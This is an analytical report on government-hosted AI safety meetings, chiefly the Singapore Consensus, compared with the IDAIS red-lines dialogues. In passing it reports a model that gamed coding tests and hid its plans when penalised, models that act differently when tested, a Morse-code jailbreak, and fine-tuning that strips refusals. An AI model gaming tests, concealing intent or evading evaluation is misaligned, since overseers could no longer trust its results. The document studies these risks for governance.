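# Government-Hosted Scientist Meetings on AI Safety: The Singapore Consensus and Comparable Cases

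## What it means for a government to host a scientists' meeting

A government hosts a scientists' meeting when it convenes, pays for or staffs the meeting and publishes the result. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, the main example is Singapore. Its government gathered more than a hundred academics, company researchers and officials in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The first meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and the second produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Both set out research problems that the contributors think deserve more work.

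About a year before the first Singapore meeting, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing without a government host and agreed on a short list of things no AI system should be able to do. Some of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, also took part in the Singapore effort, which produced a research agenda instead. It is unclear how much the government host had to do with this difference.

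### Who convenes the scientists

The Beijing meeting was an independent dialogue, meaning that non-governmental bodies convened it and the participants spoke for themselves. It was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series hosted by the Safe AI Forum. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum started as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in 2024.

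*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes what organisers hope to gain from such meetings. It covers meetings about catastrophic risks from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The participants come from at least American and Chinese institutions, most have a technical background, and none officially represents a government. The expected benefits are that AI developers and policymakers around the world would understand the risks better, and that the contacts might be a step towards deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or a global regulator.

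They expect most of the influence to come from participants going home and talking privately to their own institutions. Unlike private talk, a public statement can show that American and Chinese experts share a worry, which gives each side less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other side will skip them too.

These are hopes, and Guest and two colleagues acknowledge how little evidence they had. They drew on three earlier series or conferences, on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy written mainly with violent conflicts in mind, and on their own judgement. One of the colleagues, Fynn Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is partly a future organiser's case for his own work. But it spends several pages on what can go wrong. Colleagues at home may accuse participants of consorting with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign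 policy without permission. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs to discuss nuclear arms, apparently lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans regarded as sympathetic to communism. The guide therefore recommends non-partisan funding and neutral ground. Its two examples of neutral ground are Singapore and Switzerland.

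A body with a government mandate differs from either kind of meeting because governments formally instruct scientists to produce a text, often at regular intervals. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which regularly supplies states with scientific findings that they use in making policy. In AI, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, describes how the British government led twenty-eight countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with a short initial mandate.

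### Tracks, and who sits at the table

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* defines track 1 as the work of ministers and professional diplomats who represent their countries to each other. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and track 2 includes only private experts. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials join track 1.5 conversations unofficially, and neither track 1.5 nor track 2 carries the "official weight" of traditional diplomacy.

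By these definitions both Singapore meetings were track 1.5, since officials and private experts wrote the texts together. Having a government as host does not make them track 1, because a track depends on who takes part and in what role. Talks can change track over time. Those that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as track 2 and ended as track 1.

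Track numbers don't cleanly separate official from private participants. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds advanced models with funding from the central and Beijing city governments. Someone from such an institution may attend a track 2 meeting in good faith and still have to watch what they say.

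AI safety institutes (AISIs) blur the line between government work and scientists' independent work. They are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, and some have changed their names. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* describes the plan under which they began to work together in November 2024. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists Singapore as a member of the network and as co-publisher, with the United Kingdom, of a joint exercise in testing AI agents. An AISI researcher may therefore run tests for a government and, a month later, help write a scientists' text in a personal capacity.

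### Four signs of official weight

A text's official weight is the degree to which governments treat it as their own. Nobody can measure this directly, but it can be judged from records of four things: the meeting's mandate, the capacity in which participants attend, whether governments endorse the text, and whether they act on it.

A mandate is a formal instruction from one or more governments to produce a text. Evidence of a mandate would be a document that predates the text, such as a summit declaration, a resolution or terms of reference. The number of governments behind the mandate also matters. When one government decides to organise a meeting, the resulting text has at most that government's mandate.

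What participants say in a personal capacity does not commit their employer or government. Song and colleagues list staff of Singapore's ministries and of the British, Japanese and Korean AISIs among the contributors, alongside a notice that everyone contributed "in their individual capacities". A reader who saw only the list could wrongly conclude that their participation committed their governments.

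Endorsement is a government's formal statement that it accepts or backs a text. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement committing them to identify risk thresholds for the most advanced systems, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Signing such a statement counts as endorsement, but expressing support in a meeting shows only interest. After the Beijing dialogue, for example, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side.

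Hosting a meeting also does not mean endorsing the resulting text, though people easily confuse the two because the host's name is usually on the cover. The OECD essay, for example, was published by an organisation of governments but carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and may not reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries. A similar notice in the 2025 Singapore text covers all the contributors, including officials of Singapore's own Infocomm Media Development Authority who helped coordinate the writing, so formally even the host's staff did not commit the host to the text. Singapore could still endorse the text in a separate statement, which readers would have to look for.

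Follow-through is a budget, rule, programme or negotiating position that can be traced to the text. This is the "transfer" from unofficial talks into official policy that USIP's practitioners call for, and it is the hardest sign to establish. The clearest case in the IAPS guide is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists worked out precautions for research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from several sources). The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement, as did similar organisations abroad.

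*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) includes a remark by Ya-Qin Zhang that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in making policies and regulations. He is well placed to know and may well be right, but he was praising a series he takes part in, and he named no regulation that one could check. To count as follow-through, a measure should come after the text and cite it, or at least adopt something distinctive from it. Even then, a government may only be citing scientists to support what it had already decided to do.

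### Red lines, risk thresholds and research priorities

Texts about AI risk also differ in whether they set out red lines, risk thresholds or research priorities. A red line is a statement that a given AI behaviour or use must never occur. A risk threshold is a measurable level of capability or risk that requires a specified action. A research priority is a scientific problem that a group agrees needs more work, and it does not prohibit anything.

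The table states one risk as a red line, a research priority and a threshold to show how much the choice of form matters. The risk is that an AI system copies itself to other computers without permission. This is a standard worry because it could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The red line paraphrases IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the research priority condenses the 2026 Singapore text. The threshold and its numbers are invented for illustration.

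| Form | The risk in that form | Who must do what | How to recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | No AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. | Developers show in advance that their systems will not cross the line; governments require the proof. | Someone finds an unapproved copy, or a test shows that the system can make one. |
| Risk threshold | If a model copies itself to an outside server in 5 of 100 controlled trials, its developer halts release until an independent tester has approved new safeguards. | The developer or an outside body runs the trials; the developer halts. | The model reaches 5 and the developer releases it anyway. |
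| Research priority | Scientists should improve methods for measuring when and how AI systems become able to replicate on their own. | Nobody has a duty; funders and researchers may take it up. | There is nothing to breach. |

The World Economic Forum (2025) also uses unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line, a boundary that AI systems must not cross. It is a good example because copying is an identifiable event. The OECD essay contrasts it with a ban on "power-seeking", where it is unclear whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power should count. Some cases of self-replication are also unclear. If a user tells a software agent to finish a job faster and it starts a second copy of itself, the user may not have approved the copy. The essay handles this by describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, and then narrowing the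 gap between them.

The Beijing wording is also stricter than it looks. It concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could be in breach before anything has escaped. IDAIS puts the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. It also calls on governments to register the most capable models and large training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that developers must demonstrate compliance with the red lines to domestic authorities. *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that developers probably could not do so for many systems built on large language models, because nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough. Taken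 literally, the red line would therefore keep some existing kinds of system off the market until the science improves, which supporters regard as the purpose of a red line.

A threshold is easier for companies and governments that want to keep building to accept, because a developer may reach it as long as it then changes what it is doing. This may be why ministers in Seoul could agree to thresholds. But a threshold depends on the test and on whoever picks the number. Bengio and colleagues report that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In one case, the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its tests of an Anthropic model could not provide reliable evidence about how well the model's behaviour matched its makers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues also note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when a model crossed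 an earlier threshold. A company that sets its own threshold can change it unless an outside body holds the company to the original.

If an agreement only sets research priorities, an AI system could copy itself across the internet without anyone having broken the agreement. The event would only make the research more urgent. The agreement can fail only through neglect, which would show up years later in funding figures. Research priorities are still useful, because a ban on self-copying needs a test for self-copying, and someone has to invent that test. IDAIS called for methods to make its red lines testable. The Singapore Consensus treats red lines as a research task, and its priorities include defining clear ones for behaviour that undermines human control.

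### Two claims to test

Under USIP's definitions, a track 1.5 text remains unofficial whoever paid for the meeting, which counts against the claim that government hosts add official weight. The claim is still plausible, because a host government can bring officials into the room, pay for a secretariat and put the result in front of other governments. It would be supported if the Singapore texts scored higher on the four signs than the Beijing list, and especially if a government outside Singapore changed a budget or a rule because of them. A longer list of officials among the contributors would not be enough.

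The other claim is that having a government host keeps prohibitions out of the text. Officials have reasons for caution, and USIP's practitioners observe that experts sometimes talk more openly and break an impasse more easily when no officials are present. Guest and colleagues expect meetings between governments to turn into negotiations. A host that wants rivals to keep attending also has an incentive to keep to what the Singapore texts call an area of mutual interest, meaning safety research that rivals gain from sharing. The texts compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information. A ban on something that one of the rivals is building would rarely fall within that area. Scientific bodies with a government mandate seem to make a similar bargain. The IAPS guide, for example, cites the IPCC's aim to be "policy-relevant, but not policy-prescriptive".

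There is a serious rival explanation for the missing prohibitions. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", and places AI policy research outside its scope. If the organisers simply set out to write a research agenda, the same people might have produced the same kind of text with a private foundation as host. But the organisers may have chosen that scope because a government was hosting. Early drafts and invitation letters would be the best evidence on this. Without them, the most useful comparison is with what the same scientists signed when no government was hosting.

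## The 2025 Singapore meeting and the text it produced

The first Singapore meeting took place on 26 April 2025, a little over two months after the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The declaration called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". According to Davies's Euronews article, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, the countries that did not sign complained that the declaration was meaningless and did not object to safety itself. AI experts had also criticised it as empty because they wanted it to go further.

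Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Davies that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought Singapore's government was "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". On this account, the host's main contribution was to vouch for the agreement in public. Scientists could have announced it themselves, as they had in Beijing a year earlier, but a government was better placed to correct the impression because the disagreement people remembered was between governments. Tegmark was promoting a text he had helped to write, and his explanation covers how the agreement would look to outsiders, not whether the scientists agreed on more because a government had invited them.

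Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, gave a different history. In her *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she mentioned Paris once, as the place where the International AI Safety Report came out, and did not bring up the split. She presented the meeting as the second edition of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), which her government had started in December 2023 alongside a new national AI strategy. The first edition produced twelve questions about the future of AI, many of them about safety and governance. So Singapore had some reason to hold another meeting whatever happened in Paris. But Teo's silence about the split is only weak evidence that it played no part, since a host has little to gain from reminding American and British guests of what their governments had refused to sign.

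The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, was in Singapore that week with some 8,500 participants. Teo believed it was the first ICLR held in Asia. Her government built a Singapore AI Research Week around it, which included the safety meeting, so many of the researchers the government wanted were already in town. Conferences of that size usually pick their cities long in advance, so ICLR probably determined when and where the safety meeting took place, while Paris may have affected how the safety meeting's organisers presented the result.

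### What Singapore wanted from it

Teo conceded that Singapore may not design the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, but said it could still "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines". A country in this position gets most of its AI, along with the risks, from elsewhere and has little influence over how companies build it. Hosting is one of the few ways a small state can influence the agenda. Teo also observed, a week before Singapore's general election, that voters choose their government but have no comparable choice about who shapes AI.

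She also had a commercial reason. Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, healthcare and financial regulation, and Teo described its approach to AI as the same combination of innovation and guardrails. The Consensus opens with similar reasoning, that people will use AI if they trust it and that a backlash would leave less room for innovation. Opening the second meeting a year later, Teo spoke of a "clear ambition to become a leading AI hub" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026), which a reputation for safety would help Singapore achieve.

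Finally, Singapore was on working terms with both leading AI powers, and as host it had to keep both willing to come back. Teo mentioned cooperation with the United States to align approaches to governance, and a 2024 digital policy dialogue with China in which AI safety was a focus. Guest and colleagues had named Singapore as neutral ground two years earlier, for roughly this reason.

Teo also used the Paris summit to announce practical projects, including a pilot scheme for testing generative AI applications and a joint testing report with Japan, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. A research agenda suited a government that was already working on testing at least as well as a list of prohibitions would have.

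### From consultation draft to published text

SCAI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, the announcement of the meeting, names the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as organiser, with the support of Teo's ministry. An expert planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft for participants to improve. Its members were Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. All were academics, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and none was an official.

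More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented. Most of the detailed work must have happened in writing, before and after the meeting, because the published programme left little time for discussion (SCAI, 2025). After a welcome by Singapore and a keynote by Bengio, participants had 90 minutes on developing safe systems, an hour in smaller breakout groups, 90 minutes on risk assessment and an hour on controlling AI. The three plenary sessions add up to four hours, which would have given each participant about two minutes to speak if the time had been shared equally.

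The three sessions also correspond to the three chapters of the published text, though in a different order, so the outline existed before the participants arrived. They could add a research problem, remove one or argue about its wording. Anyone who wanted to organise the text around forbidden behaviours would have had one day to persuade a hundred people to adopt a different document. Academics chose the outline, and the chapters follow the usual steps of safety engineering and refer to matching parts of the International AI Safety Report, so the existence of a prior outline doesn't show that the government prevented such a text.

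After several rounds of revision, the text appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. IMDA officials were among the writing coordinators, so the host helped with the editing as well as the logistics. With a hundred people sending comments, the coordinators had to decide which to accept and how to reconcile the rest. But they also included researchers from outside the government, and the earlier, more important decision to write a list of open technical problems left little for an official to censor.

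Singapore's AI Safety Institute posted the paper by Song and colleagues on its website the same day, calling it "a living document" that remained open to comments. Governments rarely leave a text open in this way after negotiating it line by line, because a later change would reopen the negotiations. Nobody had made concessions over the wording of this paper, so the organisers could leave it open.

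### Who took part

SCAI originally announced a gathering of 50 people, but the participant list in SCAI (2025) has 111 entries. The ICLR conference was being held nearby, which may have made it easy to invite more.

According to Davies, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent people. The SCAI list includes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and an OpenAI research scientist, Adam Kalai. From Chinese institutions, it includes Chaochao Lu, who leads work on safe AI at Shanghai AI Lab, and Jingyu Wang of Tsinghua. Researchers also came from MIT and Oxford. Adam Gleave came from FAR.AI, where the Safe AI Forum began, so the meeting had links to the organisers of the Beijing dialogue as well as to its scientists.

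Government staff from Singapore and from the British, Japanese and Korean AISIs made up a smaller part of the contributors. The United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris, but staff from its institute could still help write the Singapore text because they did so in a personal capacity.

The American AISI is missing from that group. Davies writes that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, China and the EU, attended, which could suggest that their governments sent delegations. But the American organisations she names are companies, and the American she quotes is a professor. The United States was therefore well represented, but apparently not by its federal government. She names no Chinese company, although Chinese academics had a quarter of the seats on the planning committee. These gaps matter little if the text is cited to show what scientists in rival countries agree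 on, but they matter more if it is cited as evidence that the American and Chinese governments agree.

### The three areas of research

The Consensus divides AI safety research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that do what people want, and control means monitoring a system and intervening once people are using it. The Consensus calls the combination defence in depth, meaning that several imperfect layers of protection may catch what a single one misses.

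Outside testing poses a problem for risk assessment. To test thoroughly whether a new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, an independent auditor may need access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The company will resist, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The auditor will worry that if the company learns the test questions, it can train the model to pass. The contributors want a secure setup in which the auditor cannot directly reach the weights and the company cannot find out exactly which tests the auditor ran, and they think one can be built. The open questions are how much access each kind of test needs, how to make the setup efficient, and how companies or regulators should use the results.

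Tests are also unreliable. The Singapore Consensus mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the model's release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given dangerous capability. That weakens any risk threshold that relies on such tests. The paper calls for better measurement, partly so that developers and regulators could work with smaller safety margins, but it doesn't set any thresholds.

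One of the hardest problems in development is specifying precisely what a system should do. Engineers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, but the reward only approximates what they want. The contributors describe a model that was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. It found weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to disguise them and continued the behaviour. Punishing bad reasoning can therefore remove the evidence of the behaviour without stopping it. The contributors want methods that find such loopholes before training and on a large scale, because people cannot check every case by hand.

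The highest-stakes problem in the control chapter is how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. One proposal, scalable oversight, uses a chain in which people supervise a modest AI system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Errors build up along the chain. For illustration, if each step worked 90 per cent of the time and failures were independent, three steps would all succeed about 73 per cent of the time. In practice, failures may not be independent, because two similar models could have the same blind spot. The contributors want researchers to measure how reliable such chains are, and they cite an MIT group's proposal for doing so.

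Tegmark belongs to that group, and one of his co-authors, Subhash Kantamneni, is also on the SCAI participant list. The same chapter includes Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts whether another system's action would be harmful but takes no actions itself. Researchers usually work on what they think is important, so an agenda they write will probably include their own research. This is hard to avoid, but a funder should read the agenda with it in mind.

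### Areas of mutual interest

The contributors argue that rival companies and rival countries have reason to work together in areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus, for example, both gain from cooperating on safety, because a fault that brings down one company's plane may also exist in the other's, and passengers who become afraid of flying stop buying tickets from everybody. Sharing reports of serious AI incidents would work in the same way. The contributors also count methods for judging companies' risk-management frameworks as an area of mutual interest. Davies quotes Tegmark making the case to companies more bluntly, saying that they can share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". Tegmark added that rival governments don't want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries either.

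Dangerous capabilities are a harder case. A company that discovers its new model could help criminals on a global scale may want to warn its competitors, because their models may soon be able to do the same. But the contributors caution that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a model, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. This distinction makes sense in principle but would often fail in practice, because a rival can confirm a warning only by reproducing the finding on its own model, and for that it may need the method the first company wants to keep to itself.

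The aviation comparison has another weakness. International rules require states to investigate serious air accidents whether or not the manufacturer agrees, and a crash is hard to conceal. No comparable international duty covered AI incidents in 2025, and a company could notice a worrying event in its own systems and tell nobody. The Consensus asks AI companies to start with voluntary data sharing, whereas aviation companies share data on top of a legal system that already exposes the worst failures.

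However, the idea is attractive to officials. If they are accused at home of consorting with an adversary, as Guest and colleagues warned could happen, they can answer that sharing incident reports protects their own country. This may be why the concept suits a meeting that includes officials, though an independent dialogue could have used it just as well.

### What the organisers left out

The Consensus excludes policy, but several of its topics involve both research and policy. For example, it recommends research on mechanisms inside computer chips that could stop a computation unless it passes an authentication check, and notes that such chips could help verify compliance with international agreements. It does not discuss who should set the rules for that check or what those agreements should contain. Similarly, it treats behaviour that the Beijing scientists wanted to prohibit as something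 for researchers to define, measure and contain.

The Consensus left policy out, though people involved in it had policy views. Davies reports that Tegmark, one of its planners, hoped governments would soon treat AI as they treat biotechnology, with national safety standards and trials that a new product must pass before sale. That would be a strong form of regulation, and the Consensus does not propose it.

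Teo's speech makes the exclusion more puzzling, because she wanted the meeting to affect policy. She told participants they would discuss how to turn safety research "into real, effective policy", and complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers. But she also described the meeting as a bridge to a ministers' roundtable a month later. Singapore probably wanted to keep the two stages separate, with scientists saying which problems were important and governments then discussing among themselves what to do. This arrangement makes sense for a host that wants scientists from rival countries to sign the same text, since they can agree on a measurement problem without agreeing on regulation. It also means that the scientists had no collective say, in this text, on the questions that mattered most politically.

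### How much agreement the word "consensus" covers

The organisers decided early on to call the result a consensus. An index page from SCAI (2025), marked as last updated on 24 April, two days before the meeting, already carries the title of the Singapore Consensus, though someone may have added the entry later without changing the date. An early web page presenting Song and colleagues also describes the text as one that "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", which is different from finding out whether a consensus exists. The organisers expected agreement and invited people on that basis.

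The contributors also agreed on less than the title may suggest. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, with some considering it implausible and others considering it likely. In spring 2025, when they wrote the text, the contributors judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. They agreed that the question deserves more research, which even someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept, since disagreement about a risk is a good reason to study it.

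Agreement was also easier because the text doesn't rank its priorities. Risk assessment alone has seven headings, ranging from audits to the study of whole systems. Development covers everything from training data to mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Adding a topic to such a list takes nothing away from the others, so few contributors had a reason to object to anyone else's favourite. A ranking would have forced them to say that some research matters less, and the agreement might have broken down over that. A government with enough money for only one research programme would get little help from the text in choosing it.

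A broad list can still be useful when many people believe that scientists disagree about everything, which is the belief Tegmark wanted to correct. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor on the planning committee, told Davies that the synthesis was "a promising sign" in a period of geopolitical fragmentation. American and Chinese scientists had agreed in some detail on what they don't know, and a politician may not have known this. "Shared research agenda" would have been a more accurate name than "consensus", though less memorable.

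The organisers treated the list as open to revision. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub asked participants in a later workshop, supported by IMDA, to say what was working, what was missing and what needed to change. In their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, they also told participants that they could influence priorities "that will guide funding and policy decisions across the world", a much larger claim than the Consensus makes for itself. The Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the independent dialogues, was now helping to revise a text from the government-hosted meeting.

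### Singapore's account of the text, and its official weight

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, IMDA officials argue that the Consensus gives countries a roadmap for building on international best practice and a common language for cooperation, and encourages universities to take up safety research. They particularly emphasise Southeast Asia, where Singapore chairs the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association. A smaller country without its own safety researchers could use the Consensus to see which problems experts take seriously. Singapore would also benefit, because its neighbours would be working from a document that bears its name.

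The officials also write that the Consensus brings "operational clarity" to the OECD's principles on AI, which call for systems to be robust and accountable. This goes too far, because much of the text describes things that nobody yet knows how to do. For example, when a model's weights are public, anyone can download and alter it. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but the contributors report that a few dozen further steps of training on harmful data can often undo this. A regulator in Jakarta or Bangkok who wanted to require tamper-resistant models would learn from the Consensus that no dependable method existed. That's useful to know before writing a rule, but the regulator would still not know what to require instead.

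When the Singapore Consensus was published on 8 May 2025, it had a mandate from Singapore at most, since no resolution or summit declaration had instructed anyone to write it. It emphasises that it builds on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments back, but those governments had backed the report, not the Consensus. Its mandate therefore gave it slightly more official weight than the Beijing red lines, which had no government behind them.

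The participation of ministry and AISI staff gave the text hardly any more official authority, because they contributed in a personal capacity, as the professors did. The officials may still have made the text more realistic and talked about it when they went home.

It is not entirely clear whether Singapore itself endorsed the Consensus. Teo welcomed the participants before the final text existed, so her speech could not have endorsed it. Her officials were "proud" to have hosted the conference and praised the result warmly, but their essay, like the OECD essay on red lines, carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. The closest thing to a collective endorsement came on 28 May, at a closed-door meeting of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. Teo (2025) reported in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government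 Roundtable* that the Consensus "was acknowledged as an important document to drive future global conversations". She wrote this as chair, and the summary does not identify the governments that held this view. Acknowledging a document as a good basis for conversation is also much weaker than accepting its contents, and would not have required any of the governments present to change anything.

The Singapore Consensus attaches no funding, deadlines or responsible bodies to its priorities, so a government that wanted to act on one would have had to work these out itself.

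## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: red lines without a government host

The Singapore Consensus imposed no duties on anyone. Scientists meeting without a government host had been asking for duties since October 2023, when the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four professors convened it: Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and what the scientists asked for changed considerably.

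### Ditchley Park: red lines without a list

Nineteen people signed the first statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces in full. Most were professors. The others included the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, and a doctoral student. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and said they hoped to inform talks between governments.

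The signatories wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

They also asked for clear red lines. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to keep that possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell said that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

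But the statement contained no red lines, so a regulator would have had no offence to apply the penalty to. The penalty was also hard to carry out, because a government could shut down every copy of a published model only if it knew where they all were. The demand to register copies was presumably meant to help governments find them, but people who intend to misuse a model are the least likely to register it.

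The organisers were close to the signatories from the start. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a partner in the meeting, and the head of another partner, FAR AI, also signed. IDAIS states that the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, but its page on the series doesn't name the donors. Guest and colleagues had recommended non-partisan funding because of what happened to Pugwash, and outsiders would need the donors' names to check whether the series meets that standard.

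### The five Beijing red lines

The scientists drew up a list of red lines five months later, on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy hosted the meeting. About two dozen people signed the list, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, but nobody from the large American AI companies did.

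The IDAIS statement contains five red lines:

- Unless humans explicitly approve and help, an AI system should not be capable of copying or improving itself. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts, as well as making an exact copy.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
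- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and meant to add to it at later meetings.

The last red line protects the others. Developers test a model to show that it can't copy itself, and the test is worthless if the model can reliably hide its abilities. The weapons red line requires a baseline, because a model that only repeats what is in a library book hasn't increased anyone's ability by much. One way to measure the increase is to compare how far one group gets with the model and another gets with only an internet connection.

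The red line on cyberattacks is narrower than it first looks. It covers only attacks that a system carries out autonomously, so it excludes a criminal who uses a model at every step but makes the decisions himself. The line on self-improvement is broader than it first looks because it requires both human approval and human assistance. A company that approved of an AI system building its successor, but left it to do all the work, would therefore cross the line. The scientists may not have thought this case likely in 2024, but on a plain reading the text covers it.

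The Beijing statement adds a list of red lines to the Ditchley Park statement but drops its requirement of immediate shutdown. Instead, each country would adopt rules that meet a global standard, international auditors would check them, and the main penalty for failing would be loss of access to global markets. This could put pressure on a government that cared about exports but not about the red lines. It would work only if the largest markets agreed to shut out a country that failed, and those markets include the United States and China, the countries that needed persuading.

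The signatories also repeated the demand that developers and government funders put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, is the source for the officials' enthusiasm. It names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, but none of the officials, so readers can't tell whether they came from a ministry that regulates AI, one that promotes it, or the city government. It also reports that the discussion centred on the need for international cooperation, which officials can welcome without accepting any particular prohibition. The reception was probably warm, though the organisers had good reason to report it that way.

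### Venice: how to enforce the lines

The third meeting, in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. The Safe AI Forum held it in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. A little over thirty people signed the meeting's statement, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic. The statement has three proposals.

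The first is for emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. That body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (agreed signs of danger that trigger a response). The authorities would also write contingency plans. The signatories argued that states should do this however far off they expect advanced AI to be, since an emergency might come with little warning.

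The proposed safety assurance framework would create a procedure for applying red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below the threshold, but would have to submit a safety case for a model above it. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe.

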